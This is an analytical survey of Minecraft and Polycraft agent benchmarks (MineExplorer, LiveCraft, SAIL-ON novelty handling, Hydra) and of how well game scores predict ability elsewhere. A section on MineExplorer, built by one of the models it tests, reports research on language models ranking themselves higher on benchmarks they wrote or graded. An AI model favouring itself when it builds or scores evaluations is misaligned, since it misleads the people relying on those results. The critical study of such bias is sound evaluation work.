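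Every system had a context window of 200,000 tokens, the amount of text and images the model can take into account at once. When the window filled up, the software replaced the history with a summary, which happened three to five times per stage run for DeepSeek and Opus 5.5 with basic tools. Equal windows make the comparison fair in one respect, but they may hold back a model that can use a longer one, particularly on the ten-hour mainline. The software around the models also differed. DeepSeek and GLM ran in software that Anthropic built for its own models, and Astra ran in different software from the other three. LiveCraft therefore compares whole systems, and the experiment cannot show, for example, whether Astra would also have stopped early in Claude Code.

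## Whether agents work out steps they were not told

A language model doesn't have to work out that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, because its training data includes guides that list the whole technology chain. Noticing a missing step from the surroundings is a different ability, which a person uses when they find a locked door and look around for a key. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a benchmark for this ability. Each instruction names a goal but leaves out steps that the goal requires, and the agent has to infer them from the scene.

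### From single tasks to chains

Ju and colleagues started with 3,382 atomic tasks from Zheng and colleagues' MCU. They first wanted to remove tasks that depend on Minecraft's own rules, so that an agent would not fail merely because it didn't know a recipe. For each task, they asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, whether someone who had never played could work out what to do from common sense. In the prompt's examples, hunting a sheep, chopping trees and smelting iron pass because people do similar things in real life, while brewing a potion or building a Nether portal fails. The model kept 1,497 tasks, or 44%.

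Opus 4.6 then combined these into longer tasks, playing five roles in a group conversation. One role received ten random tasks and picked one to four that could follow from each other. Another wrote the game commands that build the scene and inspected the result through screenshots. The other three wrote a rule for checking each step, looked for hidden reliance on game knowledge, and checked the logic. A step counts as hidden if the goal requires it and the instruction doesn't mention it. Making the tool needed to mine a block counts, for example, but walking to a visible target doesn't.

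People reviewed all 1,039 resulting tasks and rejected those with a poor scene, steps in the wrong order or a faulty rule. This left 813 tasks, of which 260 had one step, 254 had two, 145 had three and 154 had four. Reviewers accepted 44% of tasks when a single agent did all the design work and 78% when five roles shared it.

The tested agents see the game screen and choose key presses and camera movements. Each attempt lasts three minutes of game time, divided into 1,800 steps of a tenth of a second. At each decision, the agent receives up to 20 earlier images and a record of its recent thoughts.

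### A formula for difficulty

Ju and colleagues distinguish 14 capabilities: five kinds of perception (such as recognizing creatures or checking the inventory), three kinds of reasoning and six kinds of action. They mark which of these each step needs and calculate the difficulty of a task *τ* as

$$d(\tau) = \frac{\lVert \Phi_\tau^{\top} B_\tau \rVert_F}{\sqrt{|V_\tau|\,|\mathcal{C}|}}$$

|*V*| is the number of steps and |*C*| is the number of capabilities, 14. The table *Φ* has a row for each step, with a 1 for every capability the step needs and a 0 for the others. In the table *B*, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if step *j* requires step *i*, and every step counts as requiring itself. Multiplying the two tables adds up, for each step, the capabilities needed for that step and for every step it requires. The double bars mean squaring all the entries, adding them and taking the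 square root.

One of the benchmark's tasks is to mine coal and trade with a villager for an iron helmet. Suppose mining needs spatial perception, moving and collecting, and trading needs recognizing the villager, checking the inventory, common sense and moving. The column for mining then contains three 1s. Because the trade depends on the coal, its column also counts the abilities needed for mining, so it contains five 1s and a 2 for moving, which both steps need. The squares add up to 3 + 9 = 12, so the difficulty is √(12/28), or about 0.65. If the trade did not depend on the coal, its column would contain only its own four 1s, and the difficulty would be √(7/28) = 0.5.

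Most models' success rates fell by around half between the easiest and hardest tasks on this scale. But the formula doesn't account for whether the instruction mentions a step. The coal task scores 0.65 whether the agent is told to fetch coal or has to work that out itself. The result therefore shows that longer chains of steps are harder, but not whether leaving steps out of the instruction matters.

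### The loss from one step to four

Opus 4.6 did best of the 18 models tested, but its success rate dropped steeply as tasks grew longer. The last column shows what the success rate would be if each step in a longer task succeeded as often as a one-step task. For two steps, that is 0.777² = 0.60.

| Steps | Tasks | Completed by Opus 4.6 | Expected from the one-step rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 77.7% | – |
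| 2 | 254 | 32.7% | 60% |
| 3 | 145 | 20.7% | 47% |
| 4 | 154 | 12.3% | 36% |

The model completed about half the expected number of two-step tasks and a third of the expected number of four-step tasks. Ju and colleagues attribute the shortfall to prerequisites that the agent must infer and complete. That would explain the shortfall if the steps in the longer tasks were otherwise as hard as the one-step tasks.

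The milestone rates suggest that they were not. In the two-step tasks, Opus 4.6 passed 56.7% of the milestones, an average of 1.13 per task. The tasks it completed, with two milestones each, account for 0.65 of that. The other 0.48 must come from tasks in which it passed exactly one. If the second step really depends on the first, the milestone it passed was the first. It therefore managed the first step in 32.7% + 48.0% = 80.7% of the tasks. The same calculation for three other models gives:

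| Model | One-step tasks completed | First step of two-step tasks | Two-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 80.7% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 78.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 70.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3% | 41.3% | 2.4% |

GPT-5.4 completed 70% of the first steps but only 40% of the one-step tasks, so the first steps were probably much easier than a typical one-step task. The scoring rules are a likely reason. To "find" something, an agent normally has to be within 16 blocks of it and facing within 60 degrees of its direction, and the designers kept each scene within about 20 blocks of the starting point. The rule doesn't check whether anything blocks the agent's view, so an agent can succeed by turning in the right direction without seeing the target.

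The failures were concentrated in the last step, the goal named in the instruction. An agent that had not worked out the hidden step should have failed at the first one, where all four models did best. This doesn't prove that the agents worked out the hidden step, since an agent that wanders past the coal by chance also passes a "find coal" milestone. But it makes it unlikely that most of the failures came from not inferring steps.

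A direct test would be to run the same 553 longer tasks twice, once with the steps hidden and once with them listed in the instruction. Ju and colleagues did not do this, and some of their instructions may already reveal the steps. In both example runs they describe in detail, the task lists both steps, as in the coal and helmet task. In their printed prompts for the five roles, they ask for a clear instruction but never for steps to be left out. They ask for that only in the prompt for the single agent whose tasks they did not use.

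### Getting lost, and remembering too little

People also sorted Opus 4.6's failed milestones by cause. Navigation failure was the most common cause. Pursuing the wrong goal, the category closest to not knowing what to do, accounted for only about 10%. In the coal task, the agent hit the ore after about two seconds but did not collect the coal, then left the area and got lost.

Other tests with language models show a similar gap between seeing a target and reaching it. In *HumanCLAW*, Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models control of a simulated human body in furnished houses, while software handled balance and muscle control. The best model, Gemini 3.1, found the target object in 64.9% of attempts and reached it in 42.4%. When it also had to sit on the object, it succeeded in 16.8%.

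Longer reasoning did not reliably help in MineExplorer. Ju and colleagues tested two Qwen models, each in a version that writes out its reasoning before answering and a version that doesn't. The reasoning versions completed 8.1% and 9.5% of all tasks, and the others completed 10.6% and 10.1%. These differences are small, and all four scores are too low to show much about how reasoning affects a strong model.

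The number of remembered images made a larger difference, up to a point. Opus 4.6 played all 813 tasks with four sizes of memory:

| Images remembered | Tasks completed | Milestones passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% | 46.1% |
| 10 | 40.8% | 57.8% |
| 20 | 41.1% | 58.3% |
| 50 | 37.6% | 57.2% |

Ju and colleagues suspect that with 50 images, outdated views interfere with the current decision. The agent completed 28 fewer tasks with 50 images than with 20, but its milestone rate fell by only one point, so the harm may be partly chance. It is clearer that the extra images did not help. If the agent stores one image per step, as the set-up suggests, 50 images cover only five seconds, so an agent that looked away from the villager ten seconds ago has no image of where the villager was.

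Experiments outside Minecraft also found that a longer visual history can hurt performance. In a smaller test by Siyao and colleagues, a model reached its target in 27% of 100 attempts with one image, 31% with two, 28% with five and 13% with ten. In *VisGym* (2026), a collection of environments for testing such models, more history made models less likely to repeat their last action, but performance fell when they received the full history.

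*MOON* (2026) helps explain why the results vary. It took agents that were following spoken-style route directions and restarted them from identical positions, with and without their earlier images. The full history raised the success rate by 27.7 points when an agent was on the right route, but made recovery harder once it had strayed. Deleting the images taken since the wrong turn reversed only a fraction of the loss, so those images explain only part of it.

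An agent can also keep everything and look at old images only when it needs them. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* tests such a system on newer models. The software saves the agent's images, actions and positions in files with a searchable text index, so the agent can, for example, look up what it saw near a cave and open the original picture. In one run, the agent enlarged a stored image of a pale animal on a hillside, saw that what it had taken for a sheep was a wolf, and went to look for food elsewhere.

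GPT-6 Astra was given 12,000 steps to mine a diamond from scratch. With a lasting memory that included stored images, it passed all ten milestones in each of three worlds, compared with an average of 6.3 without any lasting memory. Given 36,000 steps to work towards the dragon, it passed 16 of 24 milestones with the memory and 6.3 without it. When it lost access to the stored images but kept the rest of the system, its averages fell to 8.7 for the diamond and 9.7 for the dragon. Three worlds is a small sample, but the gaps are large. The agents also received their position and inventory as data, so their scores are not comparable with MineExplorer's.

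In a further experiment, fresh agents had to mine iron, diamond or gold in a world that an earlier agent had explored. They succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts without the earlier agent's memory and in 11 of 12 with all of it. Copies saved before the earlier agent found the ore did not help, so the memory had to include that discovery.

### Three minutes in a small scene

The three-minute limit is very short for a test of exploration. Faldor and colleagues' Gemini agents played for more than 27 hours. Ju and colleagues defend the limit on the grounds that successful runs end early. Opus 4.6 needed an average of 51 steps (about five seconds) to complete a one-step task and 107 steps (about eleven seconds) to complete a longer one. Because that average is so low, at most 12% of its successes on longer tasks can have come in the second half of the three minutes. More time would therefore probably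 have added few successes for these models.

Nothing the agent needs is supposed to be much more than 20 blocks away, a distance a sprinting player covers in about four seconds. MineExplorer tests whether an agent can find and do a few things in a prepared area, so an agent could do this perfectly and still be unable to search a cave system. Failure is more informative, because an agent that gets lost in such a small area is unlikely to do better in open terrain.

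For longer chains and newer models, Xie and colleagues' *LiveCraft* allows a rough comparison of performance with and without the prerequisites supplied, because its stages supply them and its mainline doesn't. With basic tools and a paused clock, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.2 on the mainline, 22 points below its average on the stages. The gap was 26 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 6 for GLM-5.3-flash. Planning alone can't account for the gap, because the mainline gives less time in total and losing equipment affects everything that follows. The gap is also weak evidence of how well agents infer missing steps, because these models know the technology chain from training.

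### A benchmark built by one of its subjects

Opus 4.6 filtered the atomic tasks, designed the scenes and wrote the scoring rules. It also played the runs that the human reviewers watched, and it came first in the results. Ju and colleagues reply that people checked the tasks and that scoring follows fixed rules, which makes the model's biases less likely to affect the outcome.

Fixed rules prevent a model from grading itself generously, but the choice of tasks can still favour it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three language models write translation tests, then compared each model's rank on its own test with its rank on the other two models' tests. When a separate program scored the translations, models ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on their own tests. When the model that wrote the test also did the scoring, the advantage grew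 to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. *Silencer* (2025) also reports that models favour themselves when they generate benchmarks, and attributes this to several causes that need separate remedies.

If the translation results carry over to Minecraft, the bias in MineExplorer should be of the smaller kind. It could still matter at the top of the ranking, where Opus 4.6 completed 41.1% of all tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 37.0%. It can't explain why completion rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, because Gemini's rate fell in the same way, from 74.2% on one-step tasks to 8.4% on four-step tasks.

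The human review could also bias the results, because reviewers who have just watched Opus 4.6 fail a task may think the task is badly designed. Reviewers rejected 11% of the one-step tasks and 34% of the four-step ones. If they rejected some sound tasks because the model failed them, the published success rates on long tasks are too high.

### Common sense and the rules of the game

The filter's prompt lists "mine diamond_ore" as a task that needs no game knowledge, on the grounds that digging deeper for rarer materials is intuitive. But a player who mines diamond ore with a stone pickaxe gets nothing, and an agent can't infer that from common sense. Trading for a helmet is similar. In the standard game, an armorer buys coal and sells helmets for emeralds, so unless the scene's designer changed the trades, the agent has to know about a currency that the task doesn't mention.

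The problem is hard to avoid because hidden steps often come from the game's rules. Ju and colleagues give the example of preparing the tool needed to mine a block, and Minecraft's rules determine which tool that is.

Knowledge of the game can also let an agent succeed without working out the missing steps. A model that remembers which pickaxe it needs doesn't have to infer this from the scene, and the benchmark's prompt encourages it to rely on memory by addressing it as "an expert Minecraft player". The filter removes the most arbitrary requirements, such as potion recipes, which makes ignorance a less likely cause of failure but doesn't stop a model from using what it knows.

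Nobody checked Opus 4.6's judgments by giving the tasks to people who have never played, which would be the most direct test of the filter. Experimenters could also give every agent the relevant rules, as Dagan and colleagues did with recipes in Plancraft, so that differences in knowledge matter less. Alternatively, they could change the rules so that what a model remembers about Minecraft is no longer true.

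## Whether agents adapt when the rules change

In the ordinary game, a model that remembers the recipe for an iron pickaxe and a model that works it out make the same pickaxe and get the same score. Changing the recipe can separate them. Suppose a server's operator makes the handle require two bones instead of two sticks. A model that relies on the standard recipe will lay out three ingots and two sticks and get nothing. It may then repeat the attempt or give up, or it may look up the new recipe, see that it has no bones and hunt skeletons. No guide in its training data describes this pickaxe, so the model can only make it by revising its plan.

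Researchers studied this problem before language models could play Minecraft. Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, point out that agents trained by reinforcement learning can also fail when a few pixels change in an Atari game, and that adapting an agent may take as long as training it from scratch.

In 2019, DARPA announced a research programme on the problem called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). The announcement, quoted in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), defines a novel situation as one that violates an agent's assumptions about the world, including the other agents in it. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, one group in the programme built test worlds and invented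 changes to them, while another built agents that had to detect a change, work out what it was and adapt to it. The test worlds included Polycraft, Monopoly and a version of Angry Birds.

According to Musliner, Pelican and colleagues (2021) in *OpenMIND*, each team could start with an agent that already played the ordinary game well. The developers of the test worlds showed the teams a few examples of each type of change, then tested the agents on changes that the teams had never seen.

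### The eight levels of novelty

A novelty, in the programme's sense, can be anything from a new kind of axe to a wind that blows the player about. A working group sorted these changes into eight levels. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, print the definitions as they stood in January 2022. The table puts them in simpler words and adds examples from Polycraft:

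| Level | What changes | Example in Polycraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things that have no goals | A silver axe |
| 2. Agents | Other characters that have goals | A thief steals the player's resources |
| 3. Actions | How other characters behave | Traders hand over a finished pogo stick |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things, for instance in space | – |
| 5. Interactions | How things affect one another | A tree grown from a sapling leaves a new sapling when felled |
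| 6. Rules | Conditions that hold across the whole world | The whole map lies in a different position |
| 7. Goals | What other characters are trying to do | – |
| 8. Events | Changes that no character causes on purpose | Wind pushes the player's character |

The axe example comes from *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021). The other examples come from *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023). That paper sorts them under slightly different headings, so their places in the table follow the programme's definitions. The paper's Polycraft task did not allow changes of goals.

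The boundaries between levels are not clearly defined. Mohan and colleagues treat wind as an ongoing process, which fits level 8, but the programme's notes list wind as an example of level 6. Molineaux and colleagues report that different groups applied different standards when they generated novelties. They propose formal tests for each level in a language similar to PDDL. Under these tests, a new type of object counts as a novelty only if some action, process or event depends on it, so a decorative block would not count.

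The programme covered the levels of novelty in order. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) assigns objects to the first phase, levels 2 to 5 to the second and the rest to the third. Early papers use an older numbering, in which level 1 is a new class of object and level 2 is a changed property of a familiar one.

### A change partway through a tournament

A trial is a series of games, 100 in the Polycraft tournaments that Goss and colleagues published. The agent keeps nothing it learned in earlier trials. In some trials, the testers change the world at an unannounced point, and the change lasts for the rest of the games. Mohan and colleagues also assume that a trial contains at most one change and that it happens between games. An agent that experiments with a new tool in game 41 can therefore apply what it learns to the remaining 59 games.

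Testers can also tell the agent that a change has happened. Goss and colleagues describe a label that Polycraft includes in its reply to every command. In some trials the label is always "Uninformed", and the agent must notice the change itself. In others it switches from "PreNovelty" to "Novelty" when the change arrives, without revealing what has changed. An agent that adapts only with this hint has trouble detecting changes, while one that fails either way cannot work out what changed or cannot find a new plan. An agent reports a suspected change with the command `REPORT_NOVELTY`, to which it can add a level, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a message.

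### Measuring detection and adaptation

In a hypothetical tournament of ten games, a fence appears around the trees from game 5 onwards. In each game, the agent can score up to 100 points and states whether the world has changed.

| Game | Fence | Agent reports a change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100 |
| 2 | no | yes | 100 |
| 3 and 4 | no | no | 100 each |
| 5 and 6 | yes | no | 0 each |
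| 7 | yes | yes | 60 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | yes | yes | 80 each |

Four of the agent's five alarms were right, so its precision is 80%. It recognized four of the six changed games, a recall of 67%. It also raised a false alarm in one of the four unchanged games, a rate of 25%. Muhammad and colleagues average precision and recall into a single detection score, which here is 73%.

Measuring how much of an agent's score comes from adapting requires comparing it with an agent that doesn't adapt. In the six games after the change, the adaptive agent averages 300/6 = 50 points, half its earlier level. It averages 80 over the last three, so the lower overall average partly reflects the time it took to learn. An agent that never revises its plan might still average 25 points in the fenced games, because a tree sometimes happens to stand outside the fence. The adaptive agent's average is twice that.

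Guessing can raise detection scores when most games contain a change. An agent that reported a change in all ten games would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 60%, for a combined score of 80%, which beats the more careful agent's 73%. Musliner and colleagues saw the same effect in the real evaluation. When they removed a partly random detector from their agent for the Angry Birds world, it raised fewer false alarms but also correctly detected fewer changes. They concluded that false alarms had helped its detection score because the evaluation contained so many novelties. Adding more trials without changes would reduce this advantage.

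### Comparing the world with expectations

Muhammad and colleagues at Tufts University built one of the first agents for altered POGO games. It stores facts about the world as logical statements, such as which block is at which position, and uses the planner Metric-FF to work out the steps. After every action, the agent calls `SENSE_ALL` and compares the result with the predicted one. It treats any mismatch as a possible novelty, corrects its statements and plans again. By default, it assumes that unfamiliar materials can be broken.

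The researchers ran one of their own experiments in a grid-based copy of the Polycraft task. A fence appeared around the crafting table once the agent had collected all the ingredients. The agent had no concept of a fence, but it reported the novelty, planned a way to break through, and finished in 90.4 steps on average, compared with 87.7 when no fence appeared. When the researchers made it expect a fence that never appeared, it took 96.0 steps. They suspect that the more complicated model led the planner to make less efficient plans.

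An outside team that did not know how the agent worked then tested it in Polycraft on 180 altered scenarios. Half introduced a new class of object and half changed a property of a familiar one. Difficulty depended on how hard the novelty was to use. For example, a wooden axe might already be in the agent's inventory (easy), lie on the ground (medium) or exist only as a recipe (hard).

| Change | Difficulty | Changes detected | Tasks completed despite the change |
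|---|---|---|---|
| New class of object | Easy | 98.4% | 91% |
| New class of object | Medium | 100% | 86% |
| New class of object | Hard | 89.8% | 77% |
| Changed property | Easy | 68.1% | 85% |
| Changed property | Medium | 64.0% | 76% |
| Changed property | Hard | 65.3% | 76% |

The agent never raised a false alarm, but this is less impressive than it sounds because Polycraft supplies the name of every object, so detecting a new one only requires checking its name against a list. Mohan and colleagues call their own version of this check trivial to build. Most misses involved changed properties. The agent can detect changes only in the aspects of the world that its designers chose to track. For example, it did not detect that the testers had replaced the material of the arena's walls, because it made no prediction about what walls were made of.

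The completion rates are harder to interpret. Muhammad and colleagues also report an overall rate of 56%, but all six groups have higher rates, with an unweighted average of 82%. They do not explain the difference.

A bigger problem is that these results include no agent that ignores novelties. Many of the changes did not prevent the agent from making the pogo stick with its old plan. When a new kind of tree gave more wood, the agent kept felling the familiar kind and still finished. The researchers say it would have been stuck in an arena with only new trees unless it could recognize them as trees.

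Sometimes ignoring a novelty is the best response. Musliner and colleagues give the example of an axe in Polycraft, which lets an agent fell trees with less effort. An agent that finds one in its inventory should use it. But making one from a recipe takes more effort than it saves in a game, so an agent that has only the recipe should carry on as before. A high score in the "hard" version of such a scenario may therefore come from good judgment or from not understanding the recipe. To tell these apart, testers need changes that make the old plan fail.

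### Revising the plan or repairing the model

OpenMIND, an agent built by Musliner and colleagues, also relies on Metric-FF but does less to explain what has changed. When something unexpected happens, it generates hypotheses about what to do differently and tries them out. It may prefer a certain tool for an action, avoid a block that it has repeatedly failed to break, or remove an unfamiliar object that might be in the way. It may also try rotating a recipe in case its perception is wrong. It retests some hypotheses even if they did not help the first time.

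Musliner and colleagues concluded that such general strategies work even when the agent has no model of why the change matters. They also suggest that an agent that sometimes acts at random would get past some obstacles without noticing them. This makes a successful game harder to interpret, because an agent can recover from a change without understanding it, or even by accident.

Hydra, the agent that Mohan and colleagues describe, tries instead to correct its model of the world. It plans with PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that can also describe continuous processes such as falling. From its model, it predicts the sequence of states that its plan should produce, and it compares this with what it observes:

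$$C = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_i \gamma^{\,i}\,\lVert S_{\text{observed}}[i] - S_{\text{expected}}[i]\rVert$$

Here |*τ*| is the length of the observed sequence, and the double bars denote the distance between the observed and expected states at step *i*. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight because small errors accumulate over time. In Polycraft, the distance is mainly the difference in the number of objects, and the agent looks for a repair when the score exceeds 2.

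Hydra searches for a repair by changing one number in its model by a fixed amount, simulating the same plan again and checking whether the prediction fits better. It continues from the most promising changes and favours short repairs over long ones. For the pogo-stick task, Mohan and colleagues allowed it to adjust four numbers: the yields from a tree (normally two logs), platinum ore (one), diamond ore (nine) and collecting saplings (one).

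Hydra played 30 games in each of two altered environments where trees gave five times as many logs as usual. After one game, it had raised the yield in its model from two logs per tree to three, though the true yield was ten, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 points. The change probably worked because three logs were enough, as in the original version of POGO, so the agent could fell one tree instead of two. Felling a tree lowers the score by about 4,000 points, which would account for most of the gain.

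This result is weak evidence that Hydra can adapt to unexpected changes. The extra logs were there from the first game, so the experiment did not test whether Hydra would notice a change partway through. The search also succeeded because someone had put the yield of trees on the list of adjustable numbers. Hydra could not have used this search to learn that trees now required an axe, since that is a new precondition, not a different number. Mohan and colleagues plan to extend the search to preconditions and effects.

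The benefit was clearer outside Minecraft, in a task where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. When the cart became ten times heavier, Hydra's performance dropped to about 40% of the maximum, then returned almost to the maximum within six games. A deep Q-network, the technique behind the HUGA agent, dropped to about 20% and improved slowly even though it kept learning. Hydra needed to correct only its value for the cart's mass, which a neural network doesn't store as a single number.

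If Hydra fails to craft the pogo stick, it also looks for missing information by exploring the other rooms, opening chests or safes, and trying to mine unfamiliar objects, in that order. This rule is based on a person's guess about where useful novelties will be.

### Recorded games and a simpler grid

Polycraft names every object, so an agent does not have to spot novelties by sight. *NovelCraft* tests that ability with recordings of the Tufts agent playing POGO. After each action, the researchers saved a 256-by-256-pixel image and a text description of the world. Two of their 53 kinds of change affect the game, namely fences that block the way to trees and a tree with different bark that yields wood more efficiently. The other 51 are objects, such as a jukebox or explosives, that appear in the arena but neither help nor hinder the agent.

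Novelties are often out of view. The test set contains 20,988 pictures from games with a novelty, but the new object fills at least 1% of the picture in only 3,530 of them (about 17%). The text description lists every object in the arena, including those the agent cannot see. Loaded state gives an agent searching for ore the same advantage. *NovelCraft* reports that detectors combining pictures and text can notice a change sooner and better distinguish changed games from unchanged ones.

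Which detector is best also depends on how it is scored. Some methods that ranked highest on the usual overall measure did worse than simpler ones when the aim was to avoid false alarms. Because the games are recordings, the dataset can test whether a program notices or classifies a novelty but not whether an agent can respond to it.

NovelGym (Goel et al., 2024) lets the agent act again but replaces the three-dimensional world with a two-dimensional grid. The task is still to make a pogo stick, alongside traders and a rival that competes for materials. Experimenters can change the layout, objects, recipes, available actions, and the effects and costs of actions, and can combine several changes. The agent can perceive the grid as symbols, a local picture or distances to nearby objects.

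The platform supports planners, reinforcement learners and combinations of the two. A planner works well as long as its model is right, but it cannot discover an action missing from the model. A learner can discover the action by trial and error, but it is slow if it has to relearn the whole task. A combined agent can plan the familiar steps and learn only the missing one. Goel and colleagues cite SPOTTER, an earlier system that learns a new action when its planner can no longer find a plan.

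### Altered rules for language models

Muhammad and colleagues' agent, OpenMIND and Hydra all rely on planners and human-written models of the task. Their results show little about language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge about the game but have no explicit list of assumptions for an experimenter to inspect. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) examines adaptation to novelty in terminal agents (AI agents that work through a command line) and cites both Muhammad and colleagues' agent and Hydra.

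Novelty is harder to judge when the agent uses a language model. Muhammad and colleagues define novelty relative to the agent, so anything the agent can derive from what it already knows is not novel. Molineaux and colleagues define it as a difference between two environments, because under an agent-relative definition two agents could face the same test only if they had identical experience. A language model's training data may already describe silver axes in text about Minecraft modifications, and its developers could hardly list everything in that data. Experimenters can avoid much of the problem by drawing new recipes at random just before the test.

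The altered game should also be about as hard as the original. A pickaxe with a bone handle requires the player to find and kill skeletons, so a lower score might reflect poor fighting and not a failure to adapt. A handle made of planks, or a supply of bones at the start, would avoid this. Running the test twice, once with the new recipe in the instructions and once without, would also help. A model that keeps using sticks even when given the new recipe is relying on memory. A model that succeeds only when given the recipe has trouble noticing or discovering the change.

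A failed action does not prove that the rules have changed. Thai and colleagues' Monopoly agent infers that the game has changed when an action fails although all its known preconditions hold, or succeeds although one does not. In Minecraft, an action may also fail because of a block the agent has not seen or a bug in its own program. An agent will raise false alarms if it treats every failure as a new rule, and may never find a new rule if it always attributes failures to its code.

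The Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon faced a similar problem by accident, because of the quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command. They had to notice a discrepancy, find its cause and change their behaviour, as they would with an altered recipe. But the fault was in the software and the recipes were standard, so everything they remembered about the game itself was still true.

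## What Minecraft scores say about ability elsewhere

Researchers test agents in Minecraft mainly because they hope to learn about abilities that matter outside it. Faldor and colleagues, for example, compare killing the Ender Dragon to complex software and business work. Katarina Doctor and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Polycraft's AI lab, write in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* that rivals with hidden goals and rooms the agent can't see into create "realistic properties such as partial observability and non-determinism". Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *Safactory* (2025), describes its Minecraft environment as closer to real physical conditions because agents must rely on first-person images.

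Minecraft resembles other settings in some ways, but the resemblance doesn't show that an agent with a high Minecraft score will do well in them.

Games can also be useful to AI research even if their scores don't predict ability elsewhere. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, credit games with some of Google DeepMind's biggest breakthroughs, from mastering Atari to helping solve protein structures. Their claim is about where researchers developed their techniques, not about what game scores predict.

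### Agreement between tests

If Minecraft measures long-range planning, models that do well in it should also do well in other tests of long-range planning. Better still, their Minecraft scores should predict how well they later do a real job that requires it. A common measure of agreement between two tests is the rank correlation

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The result is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

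Scores on games don't always agree even with each other. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) gives results for seven commercial models on five games, none of them Minecraft. Three of the games show the problem:

| Model | Obstacle Run3D | Last Stand | Monster Shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.094 | 0.308 | 0.400 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.172 | 0.147 | 0.362 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.166 |
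| GPT-5.5 | 0.133 | 0.416 | 0.464 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.089 | 0.148 | 0.326 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.165 | 0.230 | 0.710 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.097 | 0.122 | 0.182 |

The rank correlation between Last Stand and Monster Shoot is 0.82, and between Obstacle Run3D and Last Stand it is −0.29. With only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the obstacle course scores are all low and close together. The negative figure therefore doesn't show that the two games demand opposite skills. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on the obstacle course and last in Monster Shoot, so the obstacle course would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for Monster Shoot.

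To show that Minecraft measures planning, researchers would have to find that Minecraft scores correlate more strongly with other planning tests than with unrelated ones. A high correlation with planning tests would not be enough, because newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so their Minecraft scores would probably correlate with their scores on history questions too. Researchers would also have to say which Minecraft score they mean, since Claude Opus 5.5 scores 30, 51 or 99 on the same survival stages depending on its interface.

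*Game2Real-Bench* (2026) links toy games to real-world tasks that require the same type of visual reasoning, and concludes that the games are informative about a model's real-world visual reasoning. Showing a model solved games as examples helped with some abilities and some models but not others. The benchmark consists of questions and answers, so it doesn't test whether an agent can act in a world over many steps.

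### Measuring the complexity of a world

Another approach is to compare the complexity of a test arena and a real workplace. If researchers could measure both on the same scale, they could estimate how much harder the workplace would be for an agent that had mastered the arena. Doctor and colleagues proposed such a scale in December 2023.

Complexity can be divided into intrinsic and extrinsic parts. Intrinsic complexity depends only on the world and the task, so it is the same for any agent. It includes the number of objects, the ways they can interact, and the possible routes to the goal. Extrinsic complexity depends on the agent's abilities. A rock in the road hardly affects a robot bulldozer but may stop a robot vacuum cleaner.

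Doctor and colleagues estimate complexity with three measures. Dimensionality is the size of the problem, such as the number of possible states or action sequences. Sparsity is how rare successful attempts are among all possible ones. Diversity is how hard the information in the world is to summarize. They usually estimate it by entropy, a measure of how evenly a quantity is spread over its categories.

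Their Polycraft example is the later version of POGO, with its traders, side rooms and rival. By multiplying the possible positions and conditions of everything in the arena, they arrive at 1.2 × 10⁶⁰ states. They count 43 actions: 31 ways of breaking, placing, crafting, trading and so on, 11 movements, and giving up. Successful agents used about 500 actions, so there are roughly 43⁵⁰⁰ possible games, a number with 817 digits. The table gives these figures as powers of ten, next to those for simpler games:

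| Game | Possible states | Possible games |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 3 | 5 |
| Qubic (tic-tac-toe in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube) | 30 | 34 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 6 | 30 |
| POGO | 60 | 817 |

The figure of 817 depends heavily on what counts as an action. The planner's description of the original POGO task has six actions, such as "get log", and the plan has eleven steps, so the same formula gives 6¹¹, or about 10⁸·⁶, possible plans. The later version requires more steps, but most of the gap comes from counting each block walked as a separate decision. Changing the interface can therefore reduce the number of possible plans by hundreds of powers of ten, even if the arena stays the same.

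For sparsity, Doctor and colleagues simplify the task to felling one tree. The agent starts twelve moves away, seven of them straight and five diagonal, and may take only 13 actions. It can make the twelve moves in any order, which gives 792 successful sequences, out of 43¹³ possible ones:

$$\frac{792}{43^{13}} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-19}$$

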